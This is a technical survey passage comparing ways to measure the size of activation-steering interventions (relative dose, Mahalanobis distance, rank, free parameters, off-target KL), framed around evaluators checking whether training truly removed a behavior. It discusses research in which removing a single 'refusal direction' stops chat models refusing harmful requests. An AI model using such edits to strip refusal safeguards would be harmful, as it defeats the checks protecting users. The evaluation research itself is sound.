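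Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one strength for all features, whereas they chose a separate one for each. But Wu, Arora and colleagues state that they selected the strength independently for every concept, so this can't explain why the results differ, and the new labels are the better explanation.

Jørgensen and Hansen clamped each feature to 20 raw values between 100 and 575. We can't convert these values into AxBench's factors without each feature's maximum, so we don't know whether the relabeled features needed a larger or smaller push than the old ones. Their rebuttal changes the ranking of methods but adds little evidence about the unit.

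### When one unit is seven times another

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, argues most explicitly for measuring size in class differences rather than relative dose. Zhou had Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that takes images and text, judge buildings photographed after earthquakes, and it flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe ones. Since fear makes people more cautious, Zhou built a fear direction by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral photographs from its average on frightening ones, and added it while the model assessed buildings.

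At the three layers involved, 22 to 24, the residual stream had an average length of about 244 to 391. The class differences, meaning the differences between how the model represents frightening and neutral scenes, had lengths of 33 to 59. A relative dose of 1 would therefore have been roughly seven times the class difference. Zhou expected a dose that large to produce degenerate text and used the class difference as the unit instead.

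The figures show that 1 is a bad default for relative dose, not that the unit is bad. An experimenter could have used a relative dose of about 0.14, which is one class difference here. The practical risk is in choosing which doses to test. The smallest nonzero dose that Xenos and colleagues tried, 0.1, would already be about 0.7 class differences in Zhou's model.

That may have been too much. Zhou counted a strength as usable only if the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy at recognizing emotions and answered with the target emotion no more than 80% of the time. Fear passed at half a class difference in either direction. At one full class difference, accuracy on the validation images fell from 0.611 to 0.339 (chance is 0.25). Happiness passed only at +0.5. Sadness passed at no strength, and every positive dose made the model answer "sadness" at least 98.6% of the time.

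These results cast doubt on the idea that a change is safe if it stays within natural variation. A change of one class difference broke the model's judgment, even though one class difference is by definition the distance between two ordinary kinds of input. A natural scale holds only for the positions and layers where it was measured, which may be part of the reason. Zhou measured the class differences at the last token of the prompt but intervened throughout the prompt and the answer, where activations may vary less along the same direction. If the vector was added at all three layers, the additions also accumulated in the residual stream, so a nominal dose of 1 was well above 1 by layer 24.

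On the building task, adding half the class difference for fear raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. A random vector of the same length had no significant effect.

### Weighting by variance, in the opposite direction

So far, each size refers to one direction. An intervention that rotates activations or edits several directions needs a measure that covers all of them together. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) uses to recognize unusual activations. If δ is the change in the activation and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the size of the change is

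√(δᵀC⁻¹δ)

The Mahalanobis distance equals the number of standard deviations when the shift is along an axis on which the activations vary independently of the rest. When coordinates are correlated, it can be much larger. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A steering vector that moves the first by 1 and leaves the second alone produces a shift of one standard deviation along its own direction, but a Mahalanobis distance of 2.3, because the first coordinate rarely changes this much without the second changing too.

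The inverse C⁻¹ is hard to estimate reliably with thousands of coordinates, because directions with almost no variance get very large weights. The usual fix is to keep only the directions with the most variance. But a change confined to the discarded directions then has size zero, so a search for the smallest restoring intervention would end up using those directions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, also weight changes by how activations are distributed, and one might expect their measure to agree with the Mahalanobis distance. It runs the other way. They start from the unintended effect of steering on other features. If f is a feature direction, moving the activation from h to x changes its alignment with f by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this over all features other than the target gives a cost:

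(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations on reference text. They do not invert this matrix, so a step of a given length counts as larger along directions in which activations are usually large.

The two directions from the start of the section show the conflict. Suppose the activations average zero along both, the stream has length 50, and the added vector has length 5. (Nguyen and colleagues first rescale activations to length 1, which changes both costs by the same factor.)

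| Standard deviation along the direction | Relative dose | Standard deviations moved | Cost in the formula of Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |

By natural variation, the second change is ten times as large as the first. By the collateral cost, it is a hundredth as large.

Counting in standard deviations measures how unusual the new state is, on the theory that later layers handle familiar values well and unfamiliar ones badly. Collateral disruption is how much the change disturbs information the model is using, on the theory that directions with a lot of activity carry many features. Moving half a standard deviation along such a direction can produce an ordinary state that belongs to a different input.

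The average of hhᵀ is not strictly a covariance, because Nguyen and colleagues do not subtract the mean. This matters for the massive, nearly constant coordinates that can dominate an activation's length. A coordinate that always sits near 800 contributes about 640,000 to this average and almost nothing to the covariance. A shift in that coordinate is therefore very large under their formula, though the coordinate may carry hardly any information about the input. The shift is also very large in standard deviations, because the coordinate barely varies, so the two measures agree in this case.

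Nguyen and colleagues use the cost to choose among interventions. They fix the cosine between the steered activation and the target direction, then search for the lowest-cost state with that cosine. In Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, the average cost had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. However, stronger steering both raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would show a similar correlation. Their comparison with Slerp is more informative. Slerp turns the activation straight toward the target, and is equivalent to their method with equal weights for all directions. The weighted version steered more successfully than Slerp while preserving performance, so the weights seem to help. But this comparison doesn't test the inverse weights used in the Mahalanobis distance.

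### Finding a scale for a suppressed model

The hardest question in measuring a restoring dose is which model's standard deviation to use. Training that suppresses a behavior may greatly reduce how much the model's activations vary along the direction that used to produce it. Suppose the standard deviation σ along that direction was 8 before training and is 0.5 afterwards, and that adding a vector of length 10 brings the behavior back. The restoring dose is then 1.25 standard deviations if σ comes from the original model, and 20 if it comes from the suppressed model.

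The second figure could be badly misleading. If the later layers still turn that direction into the behavior, the training has only stopped the model from entering the state, and a modest push brings the behavior back. But the less the direction varies after training, the larger the dose appears, so a shallow suppression could look like a thorough removal. If the dose is measured against the feature's maximum activation instead, it is undefined for a feature that never activates, because the maximum is zero.

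The obvious remedy is to take the scale from the model before the training. This requires access to the earlier version, which outside evaluators may not have. It also assumes that the training didn't change the geometry of the activations. An evaluator can partly check this by comparing the two versions' standard deviations along directions unrelated to the behavior. If they match, using the earlier scale is reasonable. If they all grew by half, the evaluator should increase the earlier scale by the same factor.

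An evaluator who lacks the earlier version of the model can use reference data that contains the behavior. Even if the suppressed model refuses to write a harmful answer, its activations may still vary along the relevant direction when it processes one written by someone else. Raj's method for building steering vectors already uses such data, since it supplies an answer with the behavior and one without it for each prompt. However, successful training may shrink this variation too, which would again inflate the intervention's measured size.

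The choice of data therefore needs care. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses a model's fine-tuning data as its reference and assumes that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance from the average of that data are equally common. This is a sensible way to describe the model's typical activations, but if the fine-tuning suppressed the behavior, the data may consist largely of refusals, and the scale along the relevant direction could be tiny. Two evaluators using different reference data could then correctly calculate doses of 1.25 and 20 for the same vector in the same model. A dose reported in natural units is incomplete without the model, text and token positions used to calculate the scale.

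## Size as the number and rank of directions edited

Rank counts the independent directions that an intervention can change and ignores how far the activation moves along them. By this standard, adding a single vector of any length is a smaller intervention than editing a hundred directions, even if the activation barely moves along any of the hundred.

The argument for measuring rank is that a simple edit is unlikely to contain a complex behavior. Suppose training has stopped a model from writing French, and adding one fixed vector brings the French back. The same vector is added at every token, so it seems far too simple to contain French vocabulary and grammar. The weights must still hold them, and the vector only switched them on. An edit that changes a thousand directions, each by an amount that depends on the input, might be supplying part of the behavior itself.

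### What to count

The rank of an intervention is the dimension of the space spanned by all the changes h′ − h it can make at the place where it acts.

- Adding αv has rank 1, since the change is always αv.
- Removing r independent directions has rank r.
- Rotating activations within a plane has rank 2.
- Adding one of ten independent vectors, depending on the prompt, has rank 10, although no token ever receives more than one of them.

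Combining several directions into one steering vector doesn't raise the rank of the intervention. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a "low-rank" steering vector built from several principal directions, the axes along which a set of activation differences varies most. But the method sums these directions into a single vector before adding it to the activations, so the intervention has rank 1.

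The definition covers one place in the network, but many interventions act in several. If an experimenter removes the same direction after each of 32 layers and at each of 100 token positions, the count could be 1 (distinct directions), 32 (pairs of a layer and a direction) or 3,200 (separate edits). If every layer has its own direction, the number of distinct directions rises to 32. For example, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that one trained vector per layer can reproduce much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and describes such an intervention as very low-dimensional. The intervention has rank 1 at each layer, but the total number of directions grows with the number of layers.

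We can't reduce edits at several layers to one equivalent edit, because the layers in between process each change and can spread its effects outside the edited direction. Rank therefore doesn't fully describe the size of an intervention unless we also report how many layers and positions it edits and whether it edits the same directions at each layer.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest edit

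*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows how many directions one must remove to hide a concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from linear classifiers. These classifiers score each class by a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If the average activation is the same in every class, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this property linear guardedness.

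Making the averages of k classes coincide means removing the differences between them. Three averages lie in a plane, so they differ along at most two independent directions, and k averages differ along at most k − 1. Removing all linear information about the concept therefore takes at most k − 1 directions. For 18 word classes, LEACE removes 17 directions. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360.

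Many edits of the same rank would make the averages coincide. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared displacement:

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W is a matrix that rescales activations until they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that separate the class averages after this rescaling. With two classes whose averages differ by u, and with C as the covariance matrix, the formula becomes

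h′ = h − u · [uᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [uᵀC⁻¹u]

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the class averages differ by u = (1, 1). The obvious edit sets the component along u to its average. This moves activations by a root mean square of √(17/2), or 2.92, while LEACE moves them by √(2/1.0625), or 1.37. Both edits have rank 1 and erase the concept. The LEACE edit is smaller because it relies mainly on the first coordinate to calculate how much to subtract, and the difference between classes is larger relative to the standard deviation in that coordinate.

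An intervention of lower rank can displace the activation more than one of higher rank. For example, two edits might each set components of a residual stream vector with norm 50 to their averages. If the first edits a single direction with a standard deviation of 20, its root-mean-square displacement is 20, or 40% of the norm. If the second edits 100 orthogonal directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, its displacement is only 10, or 20% of the norm.

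| Measure | One high-variance direction | 100 low-variance directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 100 |
| Displacement (root mean square) | 20 | √100 = 10 |
| Displacement relative to the stream's length | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance (root mean square) | 1 | 10 |

The single direction is the larger edit by length, but the hundred directions are the larger edit by rank and Mahalanobis distance. Those two measures agree because substituting the LEACE edit into the formula for Mahalanobis distance gives a root mean square of exactly √r, where r is the rank. Rank is therefore a way of measuring natural variation for erasure. This relationship doesn't hold for an added vector, because its Mahalanobis distance grows with α while its rank stays at 1.

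Edits of equal rank can have very different effects. In the LEACE paper, using the method to remove word-class information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

An edit of a given rank covers a smaller share of the dimensions in a wider model. Seventeen directions are 1.7% of a stream with 1,000 dimensions and 0.17% of one with 10,000. For erasing a concept, the count r is the better measure because the bound k − 1 doesn't depend on width. For random directions, r divided by the width d is better because on average it equals the share of the activation's squared length that the edit removes.

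The k − 1 bound applies only to linear information. After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier or the model's own later layers may still recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE with methods that have the stronger goal of making the whole representation independent of the concept. Removing a behavior may therefore require editing more than k − 1 directions.

### One refusal direction or several

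The best-known dispute about rank concerns how chat models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one direction made models refuse less often, and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests. "Single" refers to the number of distinct directions, since the intervention removed the same direction throughout the network.

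*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of directions formed by adding a few basis directions with weights of zero or more. The cones appeared in all the models tested, which were from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *Minionese* (2026) reviews the debate and adds that recognizing harm and refusing seem to be separate mechanisms, so a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

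In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of requests that are incomplete or that ask for something the model can't do. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and benign prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

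After the safety direction was removed, models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30 to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 categories together weakened refusal in every category.

These findings are compatible because they are about different things. Refusal involves several directions inside the model, many different directions can each influence it alone, and an experimenter usually needs to edit only one at a time. The smallest effective intervention can have rank 1 even when the mechanism has five or more dimensions.

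If one direction is usually enough, most restoring doses will be 1, and a removal score based on rank will not distinguish between them. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful single vector often exists even for concepts that look hard to steer, and that the difficulty is in finding the right layer and coefficient. They allowed 50 trials per concept. When they searched only the 15 layers where the example differences agreed best in direction, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best result found.

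For some concepts, the best direction changes from one input to the next. These concepts took longer to search and reached lower final scores (a correlation of −0.46), so the evidence doesn't show that one vector is always enough. Quality also varies widely within rank 1, as the scores of AxBench's activation methods illustrate.

### Steering a hundred units

Some researchers count coordinates instead of directions. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that each number in an activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix. They call such a column an atomic unit. To find units relevant to a task, they run the model on up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers and check how consistently each number is higher, or lower, for the good answer. They then rescale the numbers of the most consistent units:

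x′ = (1 + γ)x

The factor γ is larger for more consistent units, and negative for units that are usually lower on good answers.

Their method changes at most 100 numbers, while adding a vector to the whole residual stream changes 3,584 or 4,096 in the models they tested. The best number of units to steer ranged from 2 to 100, depending on the task. In Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy on five reasoning and math tasks was 56.0% without steering, 58.5% with an added vector and 61.3% with steering of selected units in the feed-forward networks. Steering more units reduced performance, for example on COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning.

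| Units steered, out of 131,072 | Accuracy on COPA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8% |
| Up to 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

Feng and colleagues present this as steering less to achieve more. Their intervention edits about 40 times fewer coordinates than an added vector, which changes every coordinate, but its rank is up to 100 times higher. Rescaling 100 coordinates that vary separately has a rank of up to 100, while adding a vector has rank 1.

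The number of coordinates an edit changes depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along v, adding v changes a single coordinate. Rank stays the same under any rotation. Feng and colleagues have a reason to prefer their axes, since each coordinate corresponds to one column of the weights, and they found that pushing different units hard drives the output toward different sets of words. But the benefit seems to come more from which units they steer than from how few they steer. In Gemma 2 9B, their method raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 84.0%, while steering randomly chosen units raised it to only 79.1%.

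### Free parameters in the search

Rank also doesn't measure how much searching went into finding the intervention. A steering vector in a 4,096-dimensional stream has rank 1 whether the experimenter averaged it from examples or optimized all 4,096 numbers to produce a particular output. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes the optimized version, in which the experimenter freezes the model and trains only the vector to make desired completions more likely and undesired ones less likely.

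Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much one optimized vector can hold. A vector of d numbers with b bits each contains d × b bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log₂V bits, so the vector can specify at most

L = d × b / log₂V

tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues placed one trainable vector before the text, kept the model frozen, and optimized the vector until the model predicted the text that followed. They reached 1,568 tokens of prose with at least 99% accuracy. They also managed 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which a model can't guess from its knowledge of English.

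That accuracy depended on the model seeing the correct earlier tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when the model had to write the text unaided, a mistake in the first two tokens often ruined the rest. When they lengthened the target one token at a time and required exact reproduction, the same model still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens, or roughly a thousand words.

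A single optimized vector can be complex enough to contain a behavior. If a vector makes a model recite a thousand specified words, the words may come from the vector itself, and its rank of 1 does not rule this out. Tarasov and colleagues optimized an input vector, which passes through every layer. A vector added halfway through the network may hold less.

Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a vector of 2,048 numbers that is added to the output of one feed-forward network at the last prompt token. The vector was trained on 48,000 examples to make the model imitate a random network. It achieved an average R² of 0.39 on new examples of the same kind, where 1 would be perfect imitation, but failed on perturbed inputs.

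An edit's rank and its number of free parameters can differ by orders of magnitude, and either can be the larger. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the table counts as free parameters only the numbers that an experimenter adjusts to get the desired output.

| Intervention | Rank | Numbers adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, with layer and coefficient tuned | 1 | 2 |
| Best combination of 10 fixed vectors | 1 | 10 |
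| Freely optimized vector | 1 | 4,096 |
| LEACE for 18 word classes | 17 | 0 |
| Freely optimized linear edit of rank 10 | 10 | About 82,000 |

A difference of means also consists of 4,096 numbers, but they come from the model's own activations on examples of the behavior. If adding it restores the behavior, the model evidently still represents the difference between the two kinds of example. An optimized vector needn't correspond to anything the model already represents. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors, trained from the same starting point with different optimizer settings, were nearly perpendicular. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, vectors trained to be perpendicular to earlier successful ones also worked, though less and less well.

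The number of free parameters is an ambiguous unit because an optimizer may adjust more numbers than the finished intervention contains. In one variant, Tarasov and colleagues built each vector from 256 adjustable coordinates and an adjustable matrix that maps them into 4,096 dimensions. The optimizer adjusted over a million numbers to produce a vector of 4,096. The average length of text rose to 1,697 tokens, apparently because the extra numbers made the search easier. An evaluator should therefore count the free numbers in the finished intervention and describe the optimization separately.

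The amount of training data also matters, because a vector can store a single text it is fitted to but has less room for each answer when fitted to thousands of varied examples. An evaluator can test for stored answers by trying the vector on new prompts. The failure in *Beyond Owls* suggests that these prompts should differ in kind from the training prompts.

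## Size as the change in the model's output on neutral prompts

The same vector can change nearly every prediction a model makes or almost none, depending on what the later layers do with it. Some researchers therefore measure size at the output instead of at the activation. They call an intervention small if it barely changes the model's predictions on text it shouldn't affect. For example, a vector that restores a model's French should barely affect how the model continues an English encyclopedia article. If the continuation becomes incoherent, the intervention is large by this standard, even if the vector is short.

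The usual measure is off-target KL, written κ, which is the average divergence D(P‖Q) over neutral prompts. P is the next-token distribution without the intervention, and Q is the distribution with it.

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) both use this measure, but their values aren't on the same scale because the definition leaves four choices open.

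- *The prompts.* Sadeghi and Becker use sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Luo and colleagues use a fixed set of neutral prompts that has no overlap with their data on the behavior.
- *The number of tokens.* Sadeghi and Becker compare predictions only for the token that follows each sentence, while Luo and colleagues follow the model for 16 tokens. With several tokens, a paper also has to state whether it adds or averages the divergences, since the sum over 16 tokens is 16 times the average.
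- *The direction of the divergence.* D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) penalize different changes.
- *The averaging.* If one prompt in a hundred has a divergence of 10 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if every prompt has a divergence of 0.1.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain the third choice in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. D(P‖Q) is large when the intervention makes likely words improbable, and D(Q‖P) is large when it makes improbable words likely. If the vocabulary has two words and an intervention raises the probability of one from 0.01 to 0.5, D(P‖Q) is 0.64 and D(Q‖P) is 1.61. If the intervention instead lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the two values swap. Off-target KL is D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution before the intervention and Q the distribution after, so it penalizes a steered model relatively little for starting to insert odd words.

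### The Fisher information

Computing κ exactly requires running the model with and without the intervention, but for weak interventions, a formula shows what κ depends on. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the simplest place to intervene, just before the matrix W that converts the final activation into a score for every token. Adding a vector u there changes the score of token i by δᵢ, the i-th entry of Wu.

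The divergence is zero when u is zero, and it can't be negative. It therefore has a minimum at u = 0, so it has no term proportional to u, and the leading term is quadratic:

D ≈ ½ Var(δ)

The leading term of the divergence is proportional to the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. This term is the same in both directions of the divergence. Only differences between the score changes matter, so if an intervention raises every score by 3, the softmax probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero.

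Suppose again that "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" has 0.1, and that an intervention lowers the score of "yes" by c. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × c², so the formula gives D ≈ 0.045c².

| c | Quadratic formula | Exact D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 15.7 |

The formula's estimates are accurate at first, then too low, and eventually too high. Entesari and colleagues likewise warn that the formula holds only locally and that neither quantity bounds the other.

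To separate strength from direction, write u as cv, where v has length 1. The variance becomes c²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p is the list of token probabilities. The number vᵀFv measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a small step along v. At an earlier layer, the step has to pass through the remaining layers first, so W gives way to a matrix of the scores' first-order responses to the activation. Averaging over neutral prompts gives the formula that Luo and colleagues use:

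κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another. To reach κ = 0.1, the first needs a strength of √(0.2/4), or 0.22, and the second needs √(0.2/0.04), or 2.24, which is ten times as much. Matching the two vectors by length misses this difference. At a common length of 0.22, the first has a κ of 0.1 and the second has a κ of 0.001.

This is the argument against relative dose. The Fisher information also differs from the two weightings based on natural variation, the Mahalanobis distance and the collateral cost of Nguyen and colleagues. Those depend on how activations are distributed, and they rank a high-variance and a low-variance direction in opposite orders. The Fisher information depends on what the later layers do with a change, so it can agree with either ranking. Length still limits the effect at the last layer, where Entesari and colleagues prove that the divergence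 is at most ½σ²‖u‖², with σ the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A short enough vector therefore can't have a large effect on the output there, though a long one may have no effect.

The same approximation predicts the effect on the behavior. Let s be a score for the behavior and let g be its gradient, the direction in which s rises fastest. A small step changes s by about c·vᵀg. Substituting the strength that gives a chosen κ yields

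Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv)

The fraction is a kind of efficiency, the change in behavior per unit of disruption. Fixing κ fixes the first factor, so any remaining difference in effect between two vectors reflects their efficiency. Because strength grows with the square root of κ, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.4 only doubles the strength and, by this formula, the effect. If one model has a restoring dose of 0.4 and another has 0.1, the first needed about twice the push, not four times.

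### SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues did this in an audit called SteerCheck. They built a vector against sycophancy from pairs of answers and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, at every position after the prompt. Across 128 questions, the vector moved the gap between the model's scores for two fixed answers by an average of 4.23. They then asked whether any equally disruptive vector would have done the same.

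To make the vectors equally disruptive, they searched for a separate coefficient for each one until κ lay between 0.09 and 0.11. By the quadratic formula, vectors at the two ends of this range differ in strength, relative to what their direction needs, by only about 10%. The search used the neutral prompts alone, so nobody could tune a coefficient to improve the result on sycophancy. The controls were 960 vectors in three families of 320:

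- random directions in the whole space
- random directions within the eight axes along which activations vary most
- sign-randomized directions, for which they recomputed the steering vector after flipping a coin for each pair to decide which answer to subtract from which

| Control family | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector |
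|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Eight main axes | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Luo and colleagues set a significance level of 0.01 in advance, corrected for the three comparisons. The vector beat the first two families of controls (p = 0.009) but not the third (p = 0.016). They also required it to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst. It failed this test against all three families because the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was a move of 1.5 in the wrong direction. They hadn't established how often the second test would detect a vector that works, so they treat the negative overall result as a failure to confirm an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

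The sign-randomized vectors did so well because many of them still pointed partly along the real one. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 in this family, 0.84 in the eight-axis family, and only 0.16 among the random directions, whose cosines hardly vary. So even at a fixed κ, effects differ greatly with direction, which is what we want from a unit that measures the push without determining its effect.

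But the effects don't follow the formula closely. If the effect were linear in the vector, random directions should have an average effect of zero, because v and −v are equally likely and cancel. Their average effect was 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, so some of the change in the score must come from terms the formula leaves out, even at κ = 0.1. Luo and colleagues also built vectors with a chosen cosine with the gradient of the behavior score. Raising that cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27.

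In separate fits, they found that κ grew with the square of the coefficient, as expected, but that the effect per √κ was not constant. They conclude that matching κ "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". An evaluator looking for a restoring dose therefore can't measure the effect at one κ and calculate where the behavior would return. The evaluator has to raise the strength step by step until the behavior returns.

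Vectors for other behaviors did pass the whole test. One for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while one for making text less toxic passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All of them had the same off-target KL as their controls. At equal κ, the French vector changed its score by 12.5 in Qwen3-14B and by 1.23 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the layers differed and the two models' scores may not be on the same scale.

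These three passes are fragile. They assume that if the vector had nothing to do with the behavior, each pair would be equally likely to point either way. Luo and colleagues used a sensitivity parameter, Γ, to test how far the odds could depart from even before the results no longer passed. None of the three still passed at Γ = 1.10, which on the usual definition allows odds of 1.1 to 1.

The anti-sycophancy result also generalized poorly to new data. With vectors built from fact-checking claims, Qwen3-14B's score again moved in the intended direction, by 0.37, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed the test and Gemma 3 27B moved the wrong way. Accuracy didn't improve reliably in any of the three models. These results don't count against κ as a measure of size, but they show that well-matched controls can't make a vector work reliably if its effect depends on the questions.

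### From weak steering to very strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of an intervention at every strength, using a model simple enough for proofs. Its vocabulary is divided into groups of equal size, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model has no layers and learns only an unconstrained vector for each context and a matrix that converts these vectors into scores. It reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

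In this model, steering with coefficient α adds αM to a token's score, plus a constant shared by all tokens. M is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that express the concept, minus its average in the contrast contexts. Near α = 0, the prediction error therefore grows quadratically, by ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. This is the variance formula of Entesari and colleagues, with αM as the change in score.

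As the intervention's strength moves away from zero, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. A toy three-word vocabulary shows why. Suppose "joyful" has M = 2, "feeling" has M = 1 and "table" has M = 0, and their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90.

| α | "joyful" | "feeling" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
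| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

As α increases, the probability of "feeling" first rises as "table" becomes less likely, then falls as "joyful" becomes more likely. The combined probability of the two concept words, "feeling" and "joyful", rises from 0.10 to nearly 1 along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally in their model. Only the target tokens with the highest M rise in probability throughout, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. There can therefore be a range of strengths at which the concept is already prominent but the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few words.

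Tests of these predictions covered eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. Concept probabilities were estimated from 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and prediction error was measured on a million tokens of web text. Token probabilities rose and fell as predicted, and the error was U-shaped around zero strength in every model. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but at some layers and strengths the most likely token was a punctuation mark and the output broke down. The theory was also less accurate about which tokens dominate under strong steering. These were the tokens with extreme values of M when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not when it was added at an intermediate layer.

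In real models, normalization makes the error level off at large strengths, but the simple model leaves normalization out. For transformers with a steering vector at every position, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove separately that the output distribution approaches a fixed limit as α grows, so κ also approaches a limit. Two interventions near this limit can have almost the same κ even if one is a hundred times as long as the other.

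Off-target KL therefore fails the requirement that a unit keep growing with strength, but only at the top of its range. There the output hardly depends on the prompt, so the model can't show a behavior in any useful sense. An evaluator who has pushed κ close to its limit without restoring the behavior can report finding no usable dose along that direction. Being unable to distinguish between very large interventions would matter more to someone studying how models break down.

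Between the quadratic start and the flat end, the divergence can rise steeply over a short range of strengths. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) changed Gemma 2 2B's answers to factual questions, for instance by suppressing features for one US state and amplifying those for another. They report that the effect typically sets in sharply as the multiplier on the features grows. When their default multiplier failed to change an answer, they tried a coarse series of others. If none worked, they found the interval where the KL divergence from the unsteered output rose most steeply and searched it in finer steps. A coarse search for a restoring dose could also miss the strength at which the behavior first returns.

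In the middle of the range, κ may also grow roughly in proportion to strength. In the yes/no example, once "yes" has almost disappeared, each further unit of c adds about 0.9 to the divergence. If real models behave this way, √κ is roughly proportional to strength for weak interventions, κ is for moderate ones, and neither is for very strong ones. Reading a κ of 8 as twice the strength of a κ of 4 therefore assumes that both lie in the middle range.

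### Setting the strength by a limit on KL

Several methods use the divergence to choose the steering strength. The simplest is from *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which steers agents in tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house. It tries a fixed list of strengths and uses the largest that keeps the next-token divergence below a threshold.

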